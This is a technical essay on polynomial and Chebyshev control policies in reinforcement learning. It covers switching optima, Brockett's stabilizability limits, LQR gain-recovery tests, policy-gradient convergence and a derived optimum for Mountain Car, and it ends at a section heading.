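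Neither a better basis nor a richer one guarantees better learning. Yazdannik and colleagues trained networks to estimate the return of each possible action, with and without Chebyshev features at the input. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the plain network scored 250.5, the one with features up to degree 4 scored 347.9, and the one with features up to degree 8 scored only 144.0. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, degree 8 did best, but by only half a point, which is less than the spread between runs. Each figure averages just three runs, and none of these networks is a polynomial policy. Still, the CartPole result suggests that a richer basis can hurt learning, since degree 8 did much worse than degree 4 even though its features can express every function that the degree-4 features can.

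### Optimal policies that switch

Suppose that the cart's only cost is time. With a push between −1 and 1, it has to reach the mark and stop there as soon as possible. Romano and Curti (2019), in *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator*, work out the answer with Pontryagin's principle. The principle assigns the velocity a price, which measures how a small change in velocity would alter the remaining time, and the best push is always a full push against the sign of that price. For the cart the price changes linearly with time, so it changes sign at most once. The cart therefore pushes at full strength one way and then at full strength the other way. The switch comes on the curve

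x + v|v|/2 = 0

which consists of two half-parabolas that meet at the target. From any point on it, full braking brings the cart to rest exactly at the mark. The optimal push is −1 where the left-hand side is positive and +1 where it is negative. From x = 2 and v = 1, for example, the cart pushes left for 2.58 seconds, switches when it is 1.25 metres from the mark, and pushes right for another 1.58 seconds.

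This policy has a simple closed form, but no polynomial equals it, because polynomials are continuous and the optimal push jumps by 2 across the curve. At any point on the curve, a polynomial's value differs by at least 1 from the optimal push just to one side. The policy u = 0 has a worst-case error of exactly 1, so no polynomial of any degree has a smaller worst-case error than never pushing. The average error over the region can still shrink towards zero, because a higher degree narrows the strip of states where the polynomial is wrong.

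Polynomial approximations of functions with jumps improve slowly as the degree rises. According to the documentation of SeeMPS, a numerical library that uses Chebyshev expansions, such functions require "prohibitively large expansion orders". A one-dimensional example is the function that equals −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Its Chebyshev series up to degree 19 rises through the jump with a slope of about 12.7, overshoots to about 1.18 and then ripples around 1. Raising the degree moves the ripples closer to the jump, but the overshoot stays at about 18%.

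Clipping helps a great deal here. It cuts off the overshoot, and it lets a polynomial of low degree make a steep transition simply by having large coefficients. For speeds up to 1, the term v|v|/2 is close to 0.17v + 0.34v³, which suggests the policy

u = clip(−K(x + 0.17v + 0.34v³))

with some very large K. Released at rest one metre from the mark, the optimal cart stops there after exactly 2 seconds. The cart with the clipped cubic overshoots the mark by about a centimetre and is within a millimetre of it for good after about 2.4 seconds.

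Extra terms can improve this further but never make it exact. A polynomial that is zero along half of a parabola is zero along the whole parabola. A clipped polynomial that switched in the right place on one side of the target would therefore give no push along the other half of the parabola, where the optimal controller pushes at full strength. A cart under a clipped polynomial policy can also keep approaching rest at the target, but it cannot arrive in finite time and stay. Every such policy takes infinitely long by the original criterion, so a fair test has to count coming within some small distance of the target as arrival.

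The optimal control also depends on how often the control can change. *A numerical solution to the minimum-time control problem for linear discrete-time systems* (2011) studies a double integrator whose push can change only once per second, and finds that the fastest control need not always push at full strength, because a run must last a whole number of steps and so usually has some time to spare. A learned policy that pushes at half strength in a simulator may therefore be optimal for that simulator, even though the continuous-time formula never gives a half-strength push.

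More realistic limits make the switching law harder to approximate. Wang, Hu and Jin (2026), in *Time-Optimal Switching Surfaces for Triple Integrator Under Full Box Constraints*, give the law for a double integrator with a speed limit, where the action takes a third value, no push, while the cart runs at the limit. They then treat the triple integrator, a standard model in robotics, where the action sets how fast the acceleration changes. Its switching surface folds over itself, so the same velocity and acceleration can correspond to more than one switching position. No single function of the two, polynomial or not, can therefore give the position at which to switch, and the method used for the cart, replacing one term in the switching curve with a polynomial, does not apply.

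### Ties in the pendulum swing-up

Penalizing control effort usually makes the switching less abrupt. Han and Yang (2024), in *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function*, study a motor swinging a pendulum upright, with penalties on angle, speed and torque. When torque is limited, their optimal law is the usual formula for u* clipped to the allowed range, so the clipping is part of the optimum and not a defect of the learned policy.

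The difficulty is that the value function V is not differentiable everywhere. When the pendulum hangs straight down at rest, its state is its own mirror image, so if swinging left is optimal, swinging right is equally good. If V were differentiable there, the HJB equation would give a single best torque. By symmetry that torque would be zero, and the pendulum would never leave the hanging position. So V must have a crease at that state. Han and Yang computed tens of thousands of candidate trajectories backwards from the upright position and found that the creases run along spirals in the plane of angle and speed. The best motions from opposite sides of a spiral end at upright positions one full turn apart.

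Han and Yang compared their V with a smooth polynomial of degree 7 and found that the polynomial "hardly captures the nonsmooth geometry". But the polynomial was a lower bound on V, not the best fit of its degree, and it was not a policy, so the comparison gives little idea of how well a polynomial policy would do. Han and Yang also conjecture that V is discontinuous with a torque limit of 2 newton-metres, but they could not prove it.

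Where V has a crease but no jump, both choices are equally good on the crease, and picking the wrong one nearby is only slightly worse. However, a continuous policy has to pass through zero between a push to the left and a push to the right, and a pendulum at rest may get stuck there. A polynomial in sin θ, cos θ and the speed that treats left and right alike gives exactly zero torque when the pendulum is at rest at the bottom. The policy therefore needs a term that breaks the symmetry, or a little noise, to get started, although such a term would be a warning sign on the level track.

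The creases may matter less in practice than in theory. Han and Yang trained a network with two layers of 200 units to approximate V from 50 sampled values, and the resulting controller swung the pendulum up from every starting state they tested.

Another way to handle ties is to let the policy choose at random. *MePoly* (2026) uses a polynomial as an "energy" that determines how probable each action is. Such a policy can put high probability on pushing left and on pushing right, and almost none on not pushing. However, the action itself is not a polynomial in the state, and the energy's coefficients have no counterpart in a deterministic optimal formula.

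### Vehicles that no continuous policy can park

In the examples so far, polynomial policies were suboptimal but could still control the system. Some vehicles, however, cannot settle at a target under any polynomial policy. Roger Brockett proved in 1983 that a continuous policy can make a system settle at a target only if, near the target and with small actions, the system can change its state in every direction at every sufficiently small rate.

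In one dimension, the reason is that the state can settle at zero only if it moves right when it is to the left of zero and left when it is to the right. Its rate of change is therefore positive on one side and negative on the other, so if the policy is continuous, the rate takes every small value in between. In higher dimensions, the proof instead uses a topological count of how many times the closed loop's velocity vector winds around zero.

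Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, applies the theorem to a shopping cart with position (x₁, x₂) and heading θ. The cart can roll forwards or backwards at rate u₁ and turn at rate u₂, but its wheels cannot slip sideways:

dx₁/dt = u₁ cos θ,  dx₂/dt = u₁ sin θ,  dθ/dt = u₂

Suppose the target is the origin with θ = 0. Moving purely sideways would require dx₁/dt = 0 with dx₂/dt not zero. For headings near zero, cos θ is not zero, so u₁ must be zero, which makes dx₂/dt zero as well. The cart therefore fails the test, and no continuous policy can park it, although a driver can do so with a few manoeuvres. This rules out polynomials of every degree, with or without clipping, as well as ReLU and tanh networks. The Weierstrass theorem does not help, because it covers only continuous functions and the laws that do park the cart are discontinuous.

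Having fewer actions than states does not always prevent a polynomial policy from stabilizing a system. Sontag gives the system dx₁/dt = x₁u, dx₂/dt = x₂u, which has one action for two states, and the polynomial u = −(x₁² + x₂²) stabilizes it.

Another of his examples, dx/dt = x + u³, can be stabilized at zero by a continuous policy but not by a polynomial. The continuous policy u = −∛(2x) works, but it is infinitely steep at zero. Near zero, a polynomial with no constant term is at most proportional to x, so u³ is at most of order x³, which is too small to cancel the drift x. With u = −10x, for instance, the state settles about 0.03 from zero. A larger gain reduces that distance but cannot eliminate it. An error that small is harmless for many purposes, so a policy can fail the formal requirement of settling at zero and still earn a good return.

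There are several ways around Brockett's theorem. It applies only to policies that depend on the current state alone, so it does not cover a polynomial that also takes a clock signal such as sin t as an input. *Small-time stabilization of nonholonomic or underactuated mechanical systems* (2019) lists both continuous time-dependent laws and discontinuous laws for the same kind of vehicle. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) relaxes the goal instead. With random actions, the probability distribution of the state can converge even where a smooth deterministic policy could not bring the state to a point.

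Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, consider a point that always moves at speed 1 and can choose only its direction. Heading straight for the target works, and this policy is discontinuous only at the target. No continuous policy can succeed, because the point would have to slow down as it arrives, and its speed is fixed.

### Outside the training region

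Learned polynomials, like Al'brekht's truncated series, can go wrong far from the target because the highest-degree terms dominate there. The Chebyshev basis makes this easy to miss, because its terms stay between −1 and 1 inside the interval. If training leaves a coefficient of 0.01 on T₁₀, that term changes the action by at most 0.01 within the interval, but by 0.42 ten per cent beyond its end and by about 76 fifty per cent beyond. No other polynomial of the same degree that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval grows faster outside it. A ReLU network grows at most linearly, though the direction of its action can be just as wrong.

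Clipping the output limits the size of such an error but does not correct its sign. With clipping, the cart policy that pushes the wrong way beyond 2.83 metres would still do so, though at no more than full strength, and the cart would still leave the track. Clipping the *inputs* to the training range before evaluating the polynomial keeps the action within the range seen in training, but the policy then treats a cart far past the end of the range the same as one just past it.

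Clipped and tanh-squashed policies are also not polynomials, except in trivial cases. A clipped policy is constant wherever the action is at its limit, and a polynomial that is constant on any open region is constant everywhere. A tanh policy is bounded, and the only bounded polynomials are constants. Algebraic proofs need extra cases to handle the limits, and for some classes of clipped systems, no algorithm can always decide whether the loop settles.

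Clipping lets a polynomial represent some optimal control laws with far fewer coefficients. The policy clip(−5x), for example, needs one. An unclipped polynomial of degree n has to approximate the policy's two kinks, and its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, as it does for |x|. Clipping never makes an approximation worse, provided that the target policy stays within the same limits.

Comparing a formula like Botteghi and Fasel's with a series from Al'brekht's method requires expanding the tanh first. Near zero, tanh z is about z − z³/3, so applying tanh to a polynomial preserves the gain at the target but changes the cubic coefficient. For example, tanh(−0.8x) contains a term of about +0.17x³, although the polynomial inside it has no cubic term.

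## Linear test problems: does learning recover the known gain?

Most optimal controllers are not polynomials, so a learned polynomial that differs from them may still be the best polynomial policy. For the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), however, the optimal controller is a polynomial of degree 1, so if training fails to find it, the policy class is not the reason. Hao Li (2026), in *Handling Control System Optimality*, derives the best gain among linear policies and then uses the calculus of variations to show that no other control, linear or not, does better.

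In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) recommend LQR as a benchmark because the experimenter can always compute the highest achievable reward, even when the learning program is not given the equations of motion. Nobody knows the highest achievable reward on the popular simulated walking tasks.

### Three measures of a match

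One state is enough to show the difficulties. Let

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ

with a cost of x² + u² at each step, no discounting and no end to the run. With V = Px², the Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1. So P = 1.618, the optimal policy is u = −0.618x, and the total cost from x = 1 is 1.618. Any other gain k between 0 and 2 multiplies the state by 1 − k at each step and costs

C(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²)

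from the same start.

Suppose that training returns a gain of 0.70. Its *coefficient distance* from the optimum is 0.082, or 13%. The *action difference* is the largest gap between the two pushes over a stated region, here 0.082 for x between −1 and 1. The *regret* is the extra cost, 1.637 against 1.618, or 1.2%. Now suppose that another training run, this time with a cubic policy, returns u = −0.5x − 0.12x³:

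| Policy | Error in the gain | Largest action difference, −1 to 1 | Extra cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70x | 13% | 0.082 | 1.2% |
| −0.5x − 0.12x³ | 19%, plus a needless cubic term | 0.045 | 0.3% |

The cubic behaves better despite its worse coefficients because its two errors nearly cancel at x = 1. They don't cancel further out, so its cost starting from x = 3 is two and a half times the optimum, and beyond about 3.54 the state grows without limit. An action difference or a regret therefore means little without the region or starting states used to calculate it.

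Completing the square explains why regret is so forgiving. In this example it equals

(1 + P) × the sum of (u − u*)² along the run

and Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove an identity that gives the same result for linear policies with any number of states. Errors enter as squares, so small ones nearly vanish. Every gain from 0.548 to 0.693 costs within 1% of the optimum. A paper that reports a regret of 1% has left the gain uncertain by more than a tenth in either direction.

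In other problems, a smaller error in the gain can do much more harm. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) uses a toy model of data-centre cooling in which three heat sources warm themselves and each other by about 1% per step, and the objective penalizes control effort a thousand times as heavily as temperature. For the temperature pattern that grows fastest, in which all three sources are warm together, the optimal gain is about 0.063, and the temperatures grow without bound if the gain is below 0.024. A gain that is 0.04 too low therefore makes the regret infinite, though this error is half the size of the harmless one above.

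"Regret" has a second meaning in this literature. *A New Approach to Controlling Linear Dynamical Systems* (Brahmbhatt, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) allows arbitrary disturbances and changing costs, and measures regret against the best linear policy chosen in hindsight, which need not be the best possible controller. The paper's controller computes its action from filtered past disturbances, so it can come close to a linear policy in cost without having a state gain to compare.

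### Do both controllers solve the same problem?

With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal gain in the scalar example is

k = 0.9P/(1 + 0.9P), where P = 1 + k

which gives 0.588. A program that learned exactly this would look 5% wrong beside the undiscounted formula, though it had made no error at all. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the trap. It builds its test from a linearized pole on a cart with a time step of 0.02, solves the Riccati equation for the *discounted* problem, and tracks the cost gap to that optimum during training.

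Discounting can make the optimal policy unstable as well as shift its gain. *A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) notes that the discounted optimum may not stabilize the system. In the cooling model with a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy lets the fastest-growing pattern increase by about 1.1% per step forever, because the damage comes too late to count for much. A program that learned this policy would score perfectly on all three measures even though the data centre would overheat.

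The length of a run also matters. If a run stops after a fixed number of steps and its final state is not penalized, the last action should be zero. Going backwards from that step, the optimal gains are 1/2, 3/5, 8/13 and so on, soon settling near 0.618. No single gain is therefore optimal for the whole run, although the difference is slight on a long run.

The optimal gain also depends on the time step. The scalar example describes a computer that controls dx/dt = u by updating u once a second, with costs also counted once a second. The optimal gain is 1 in continuous time, 0.951 with ten updates a second, and 0.618 with one. Using the continuous-time gain in the one-second system raises the cost from 1.618 to 2, an increase of 24%.

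Random disturbances added to the state do not change the optimal gain if they average zero and are independent from step to step. But they make the undiscounted total cost infinite, so one has to compare average costs per step instead. Disturbances that grow with the size of the control input lower the optimal gain.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train policies with a bonus for varied actions, a common way to encourage exploration, in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*. For LQR, the best policy is then a normal distribution centred on the usual linear action. In the scalar example with discount 0.9 and a bonus weight of 0.1, its standard deviation would be about 0.14. A single sampled action can easily differ from the formula by that much even when the policy is optimal, so Zhang and colleagues examine whether their method learns the optimal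 distribution of actions.

*Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* rescales each measurement by its running mean and variance before the policy receives it, an easily missed step that changes the units of the learned gain. If x had a standard deviation of 0.25, a true gain of 0.618 would appear in such a policy as 0.155. The experiments also use a discount factor of 0.99 and limit the size of the actions, so the textbook LQR gain is not exactly optimal for that training problem. In the scalar example, a limit of 0.5 on the push would take effect at x = 0.81.

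The sign of K also needs checking, because conventions differ. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, write u = Kx, while Fazel and colleagues write u = −Kx. Fazel and colleagues also print a minus sign in their formula for the optimal K, apparently by mistake, since their gradient formula gives a plus. Using both minus signs would turn the scalar policy into u = +0.618x, which enlarges the state by 62% at every step.

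### Why gradient descent finds the gain

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the coefficients in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. In the scalar example the slope of the cost is

C′(k) = 2(k² + k − 1)/(2k − k²)²

and between 0 and 2 it is zero only at k = 0.618. Start from k = 1.5 and repeatedly subtract 0.05 times the slope. The gain falls to 1.01, then 0.91, and after ten steps it is 0.640. At that point the cost is within 0.1% of the optimum while the gain is still 3.6% too large. As the slope flattens, the coefficients are the last thing to converge, and someone who stops training when the return levels off will stop early as far as they are concerned.

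The same step size fails when learning starts at k = 1.9. Near k = 2 the closed loop is barely stable and the cost curve is almost vertical, so a single step moves k to −10.6, where the state grows without bound and the cost is infinite.

With several states, it is less obvious that this approach should work. Fazel and colleagues show that with three or more states the cost need not be a convex, bowl-shaped function of the gains. Two gain matrices can each stabilize a system while their average does not. They nevertheless prove that gradient descent reaches the optimal cost, using a property called *gradient domination*:

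C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

Here K is the matrix of gains, K* the optimal one, and λ a constant that depends on the problem. Wherever the gradient is small, the cost is close to optimal, so there are no suboptimal local minima. The gradient is 2EΣ, where E is zero exactly when K satisfies the optimality condition, and Σ is the sum of the products of the states along the runs. If the runs cover every direction of the state space, the gradient is zero only when E is zero, which happens only at the optimum.

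That is where one of the theorem's conditions comes from: the starting states must be random and vary in every direction. The theorem also requires

- a first policy that already stabilizes the system,
- strictly positive costs on every direction of state and action,
- a step size small enough for the starting cost, which rules out the jump from 1.9.

For simplicity, the proof leaves out disturbances after the start. The most restrictive assumption in practice is probably that the first policy is stabilizing, since for an unstable machine someone has to find such a policy before learning starts.

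In the model-free version, Fazel and colleagues estimate the gradient without equations for it. They add small random changes to the gains, run the system with each changed set, and record the costs. The average of the changes, each multiplied by its cost, is the estimate. They prove that the method succeeds with high probability using a number of runs that grows only polynomially with the problem's size and the accuracy required.

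The guarantee concerns the cost, but for LQR it also bounds the error in the coefficients. By the regret identity, a regret of ε keeps the overall error in the gains below √(ε/(μρ)), where μ measures how much the starting states vary in their least varied direction and ρ is the smallest weight on control effort. Because of the square root, the regret has to fall a hundredfold to guarantee one more correct digit in the gains. If the starting states hardly vary in some direction, μ is tiny and the bound guarantees very little about the gains.

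Later work has reduced the number of interactions (single steps of the system) needed to reach a regret of ε. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, trace the gradient-based results that followed Fazel and colleagues, in which this number grew as 1/ε⁵, 1/ε², 1/ε^1.5 and finally 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the regret tenfold takes 100,000 times as many interactions at the first rate and ten times as many at the last.

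Li and Xie keep the 1/ε rate with only a few interactions per update. Some earlier methods collected a large batch before each update to make the estimated gradient nearly exact. Others used few interactions, but their guarantees held only on average and assumed that every policy was stable. Li and Xie prove that if the initial policy is stable, then with high probability all later ones are too. Making the chance of failure much smaller requires comparatively few extra interactions.

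Fazel and colleagues left open how to estimate the steps of Gauss–Newton, a faster method, from samples. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) does this for noisy data by estimating the matrices the method needs.

*Parallel Policy-Gradient Methods for Parameter Optimization of Nonlinear Feedback Controllers* (2026) checks the coefficients directly, which is rarer. On a randomly generated linear system, its gain converged to the one from the Riccati equation, and the closed loop was stable at every iteration. However, the system was already stable without control, with its slowest mode decaying by roughly 15% per step, so a policy of no action would have been a valid starting point.

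### The price of learning without a model

Recovering the known gain is a good test of a reinforcement-learning method, but reinforcement learning is usually a poor way to find that gain. One can instead fit the matrices A and B to data and solve the Riccati equation for the fitted system. Li and Xie point out that, without disturbances, a fixed number of interactions determines the system exactly if the data are varied enough. In a scalar system xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ, two suitable steps determine a and b, and therefore the exact gain, so the number of steps needed does not grow with 1/ε.

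Recht tested the approaches on a discrete-time version of the frictionless cart with a little noise. Each simulation lasted ten steps, and the policy had two gains. After one simulation with random pushes, the fitted model was correct to three digits and its controller was nearly optimal. Least-squares policy iteration, which estimates the value of the current policy and then improves the policy, also needed only ten observations. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples as the fitted model, and Recht could not get it to converge without using an adaptive step size and subtracting the average past reward.

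Tu and Recht show that tuning alone does not explain the gap. They chose a special family of problems with no penalty on control effort, in which the optimal action completely cancels the predictable part of the next state, so that policy gradient provably converges. In the table, n is the number of states, d the number of actions, T the length of a run and N the number of runs.

| Method | Regret after many runs, up to constants | Effect of doubling n |
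|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most nd/N | 2 times |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | at least T²dn³/N | 8 times |
| Policy gradient, true value function | at least Tdn²/N | 4 times |
| Policy gradient, true advantage function | at least d²n/N | 2 times |

A *baseline* is subtracted from the measured return to make the gradient estimate less noisy. The *advantage* of an action is how much it improves on the policy's usual return from that state. The last two rows favor policy gradient because they assume these functions are given, when in practice the program has to estimate them. Even so, none of policy gradient's rates matches the fitted model's when there are many actions. Tu and Recht prove that, for this family, no method that explores with noisy linear policies can improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor. The result holds in the limit of many runs and for one choice of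 step sizes, and it does not cover LQR in general.

In the cooling example, noise can make a heat source appear in the fitted model to cool down on its own. The controller then cools it too little, and the real temperature climbs. In Recht's experiments, controllers that treated the fitted model as exact often failed to stabilize the system. Controllers designed to work for every model within the estimated error did much better. The model-free methods were still far from the optimum with ten times as much data, and least-squares policy iteration, which learned quickly on the cart, did worse than random search.

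Li and Xie, by contrast, make a case for gradient methods. A model-based method has to gather enough data before it first improves the policy, and may need substantial computation between improvements, whereas a gradient method that needs little computation per update starts improving almost at once. This is an advantage when simulated data is easy to generate, but it doesn't help much if each interaction wears out a machine.

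The choice isn't all or nothing, either. Al Makdah, Kosut and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Dynamics meets Linear MDPs*, treat a known linear system in an unknown environment, such as a battery that has to respond to changing electricity demand. With x for the battery's state and s for the demand, they derive the optimal action in closed form:

u = Kₓx + Kₛs + Kₕ Σ φᵢ(s)hᵢ

All three gain matrices follow from a Riccati equation and the known costs, and they can vary with time. The functions φᵢ are features of the environment chosen in advance, and only the numbers hᵢ are learned. If the features are polynomials, the whole policy is polynomial. A mismatch in Kₓ would be a programming error, but one in the last term could come from too little data.

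This separation holds only if the battery cannot influence the demand and the features capture exactly how demand changes from one step to the next. The first condition also means that the program does not need to explore. Under both conditions, the total regret over L runs grows roughly as √L, so the average regret per run roughly halves when the number of runs quadruples.

### What carries over to nonlinear tasks

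A program that recovers a known gain has passed a useful check on its rewards, signs, units and discount factor. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method with the 1,760 coefficients of a full cubic policy for the flame-front problem if it cannot find two gains on a linear cart.

The convergence theorem covers only linear policies, so success with them carries over less readily to polynomial policies, even on the same scalar task. In discrete time, any unclipped polynomial policy of degree 2 or more drives the state further from zero once it is far enough out. Normally distributed starting states have a nonzero probability of being that far out, so the expected infinite-horizon cost is infinite however small the extra coefficient. Training might never reveal this, because such starts can be extremely rare. With u = −0.618x − 0.001x³, the state diverges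 only if it starts beyond about |x| = 37, which practically never happens when the standard deviation is 1. A test of cubic policies on LQR should therefore check whether the higher coefficients shrink towards zero, as well as whether the gain is right.

*Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the convergence guarantee to problems close to LQR. In nonlinear problems further from LQR, the best cubic policy depends on the states that training visits, whereas the optimal gain in LQR is the same for all starting states. A correct gain at the target also no longer determines the behaviour everywhere, as the earlier example with a cubic drift showed.

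The linear results do supply a sense of scale. In the scalar problem, where the optimum is unique and the policy can represent it exactly, a regret of 1% is compatible with a gain that is 12% off. When a learned polynomial on a harder task has a similar regret, coefficient differences of that size are no sign that it has found a different strategy. (Nor would identical gains reveal the cost function, since doubling both cost weights, for instance, leaves the gain unchanged.)

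## Mountain Car: a benchmark with a derived optimum

Few nonlinear benchmarks have a known optimum to compare a learned policy with. In 2026, Stefan Huber, Hannes Unger, Georg Schäfer and Jakob Rehrl derived the optimal control for Mountain Car, one of the oldest tasks in reinforcement learning, in *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem*. They also measured how far trained networks and polynomials fall short of it.

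### The task

A car stands in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so the car has to rock back and forth until it is moving fast enough to climb. The task dates from Moore's (1990) doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*, about robots that learn a model of their own motion from sensor data.

Many researchers now use the simulator in Gymnasium, a library of test tasks. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, each step updates the velocity v first and then the position x:

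v ← v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x ← x + v

The push u lies between −1 and 1. The constant 0.0015 is the engine power, and 0.0025 sets the strength of gravity along the slope. The valley floor is at x = −π/6, about −0.52, and the car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. The goal flag is at 0.45. A wall at −1.2 stops the car completely, and the speed cannot exceed 0.07.

Each step subtracts 0.1u² from the return, where u is the push, and reaching the flag adds 100. The run ends at the flag or after 999 steps. A successful run therefore returns 100 minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared pushes. A failed run returns at most zero, and it returns zero only if the car never pushes.

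Mountain Car is a pendulum in disguise. With θ = 3x + π/2, the equations become, in continuous time,

d²θ/dt² = −0.0075 sin θ + 0.0045u

which describes a pendulum with a weak motor. The flag is at 167 degrees from the hanging position, and the wall is at 116 degrees on the other side. Small swings take about 73 steps there and back.

From the valley floor, full throttle to the right gets the car only to about x = −0.05, where it stalls and rolls back. Always pushing at full strength in the direction of motion is a very crude rule, but it works. From x = −0.5, the car first runs left to about −1.04, then right past the flag, in about 80 steps, for a return of about 92. Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, the documentation of an earlier version of the task, sets a return above 90 as the target, which this rule meets.

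Just reaching the flag is even weaker evidence. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026), a policy that pushed at full strength in random directions, holding each push for ten steps, reached the goal region in 72% of its episodes. Unlike Gymnasium, these experiments did not end the episode at the flag. Telling a good policy from a lucky one on this task requires looking at the effort it used.

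### Deriving the shape of the optimum

In *Department of Information Technologies Achieves Research Success on the International Stage* (2026), Huber's university, Salzburg University of Applied Sciences (FH Salzburg), attributes the solution to a new mathematical approach and not to traditional optimal control. But Pontryagin's principle, a traditional tool, gives much of the structure in a few lines. The derivation below, which is separate from the university's, treats time as continuous and initially ignores the limits on push, speed and position.

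Write p for the engine power, 0.0015, and a dot for a rate of change. Then ẋ = v and v̇ = pu − 0.0025 cos(3x), and the cost to minimize is the integral of 0.1u². As in the time-optimal cart problem, the principle attaches a price to each state variable: λ is the rise in the remaining cost per unit of extra position, and μ is the same for velocity. Together with the running cost they form the *Hamiltonian*:

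H = 0.1u² + λv + μv̇

At every moment the best push u minimizes H, so 0.2u + pμ = 0. The velocity costate μ changes at the rate μ̇ = −λ. (λ has a similar equation, but the argument doesn't need it.) H stays constant along the run, and the constant is zero if the run's duration isn't fixed.

The first two conditions give μ = −0.2u/p and λ = 0.2u̇/p. Put these into H = 0, divide by u², and the result is

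(uv̇ − vu̇)/u² = p/2

The left-hand side is the rate of change of v/u. So v/u grows linearly with time, and

u = v/(C + pt/2)

for some constant C that depends on the start and on the number of swings. The optimal car pushes in the direction in which it is already moving, in proportion to its speed, with a gain that slowly falls.

This formula does not include the shape of the hills. The shape still affects C and the speed at each moment, but the same relation between push and velocity would hold in any valley.

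This is because a push u at velocity v adds energy at the rate puv and incurs a penalty of 0.1u². The faster the car is moving, the more energy a given push adds, so the car should push hardest as it crosses the valley floor and not at all where it turns round. The gain falls because energy added early is more useful, as it makes the car faster on every later swing and so increases the energy that each later push adds. For small swings, the falling gain exactly offsets the rising speed, so the peak push is the same on every swing.

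The car may reach the flag at any speed, so extra speed there has no value and μ must be zero on arrival. The push is then zero too, and by the formula so is the velocity, which means that the car just barely reaches the flag. This is enough for the benchmark, which stops the run at 0.45. The top of the hill is at about 0.52, so the car would roll back if the simulation continued.

### The clock and the wall

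Pontryagin's principle gives conditions that every optimum must meet, but some runs that meet them are not optimal. Mountain Car has one candidate for each number of swings, and candidates with more swings have lower cost. Without a wall and a time limit, there would be no optimal run. For example, the linear policy u = κv, with constant gain κ, accrues cost at a rate of 0.1κuv and gains energy at a rate of puv, so its total cost is 0.1κ/p times the energy needed, or about 0.11κ from x = −0.5. Halving the gain therefore halves the cost, though the car takes longer.

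A binding time limit changes the formula. Suppose that one more unit of time would save an amount η. The Hamiltonian is then −η instead of zero, and the same algebra gives

d(v/u)/dt = p/2 + 5pη/u²

The push is no longer proportional to velocity. At a turning point, where v = 0, the equation requires u and v̇ to have the same sign, so the car is already pushing in the direction it is about to go. It starts to push back before it has stopped climbing, which shortens the swing. The car also crosses the flag faster than it needs to. The 999 steps leave room for about a dozen full swings, and shortening them helps only if it makes room for one more.

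At the wall, x = −1.2, the hill on the left is lower than the flag on the right. A car leaves the wall with no more energy than it has at rest there, so it must gain the rest in a single crossing. That last crossing incurs a penalty of at least about 0.14, however much time is available. The crossing also requires a constant gain of at least about κ = 4.9. Below that, the car repeatedly leaves the wall, fails to reach the flag and rolls back into the wall. At κ = 4, it turns back about 0.1 short of the flag.

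Once the car has touched the wall, the formula holds again with a new C. In a rough calculation of the best run within 999 steps from x = −0.5, the push peaks at about 0.07 while the car builds up its swings, and the gain falls from above 30 to about 1.4. After the car touches the wall, the gain jumps to about 5, and the push peaks at about 0.26 on the final climb. The car never reaches the speed limit or the limit on the push. The total cost is about 0.36.

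| Policy, starting from x = −0.5 | Steps to the flag | Approximate return |
|---|---|---|
| No push | never | 0 |
| Full push in the direction of motion | 80 | 92 |
| u = 10v | 550 | 98 |
| u = 6v | 750 to 900 | 99 |
| Best run within the limit | just under 999 | 99.6 |

These are hand estimates in continuous time, but a policy with one coefficient clearly gets within about a point of the best possible return. This fits Huber and colleagues' finding that the optimal control is "quite simple".

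The one-coefficient policy can fail when the car starts at or near the valley floor, which the table does not show. A car that starts exactly on the floor has no velocity, so it gets no push and stays there. One that starts close to the floor takes a long time to build up speed. With u = 6v, roughly one in ten of the benchmark's random starts would run out of time, and each failure forfeits 100 points. With u = 10v, fewer than one in a hundred would, so although the higher gain is worse from x = −0.5, it is much better on average.

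Every continuous policy has such a dead spot. For a car at rest, gravity is stronger than the engine both at the wall, where it pulls right, and at x = 0, where it pulls left. Under a continuous policy, the engine must therefore balance gravity exactly somewhere in between. Adding a small constant push only moves the dead spot. To be safe, a policy has to place it outside the starting range, which takes a firm push when the car is at rest near the floor.

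The exact optimum is also not a function of position and velocity alone, because the right push depends on how much time is left. One can get close, since the energy of the swing reveals roughly how far the run has progressed. During the build-up, the optimal push is approximately

u = 0.07 v/√(v² + 0.00167(1 + sin 3x))

The square root is the speed the car would have on the valley floor with its present energy. This rule has a closed form but is not a polynomial. It has no limit as the car comes to rest on the floor, so a polynomial can approximate it well only away from that point.

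### Earlier comparisons with numerical optima

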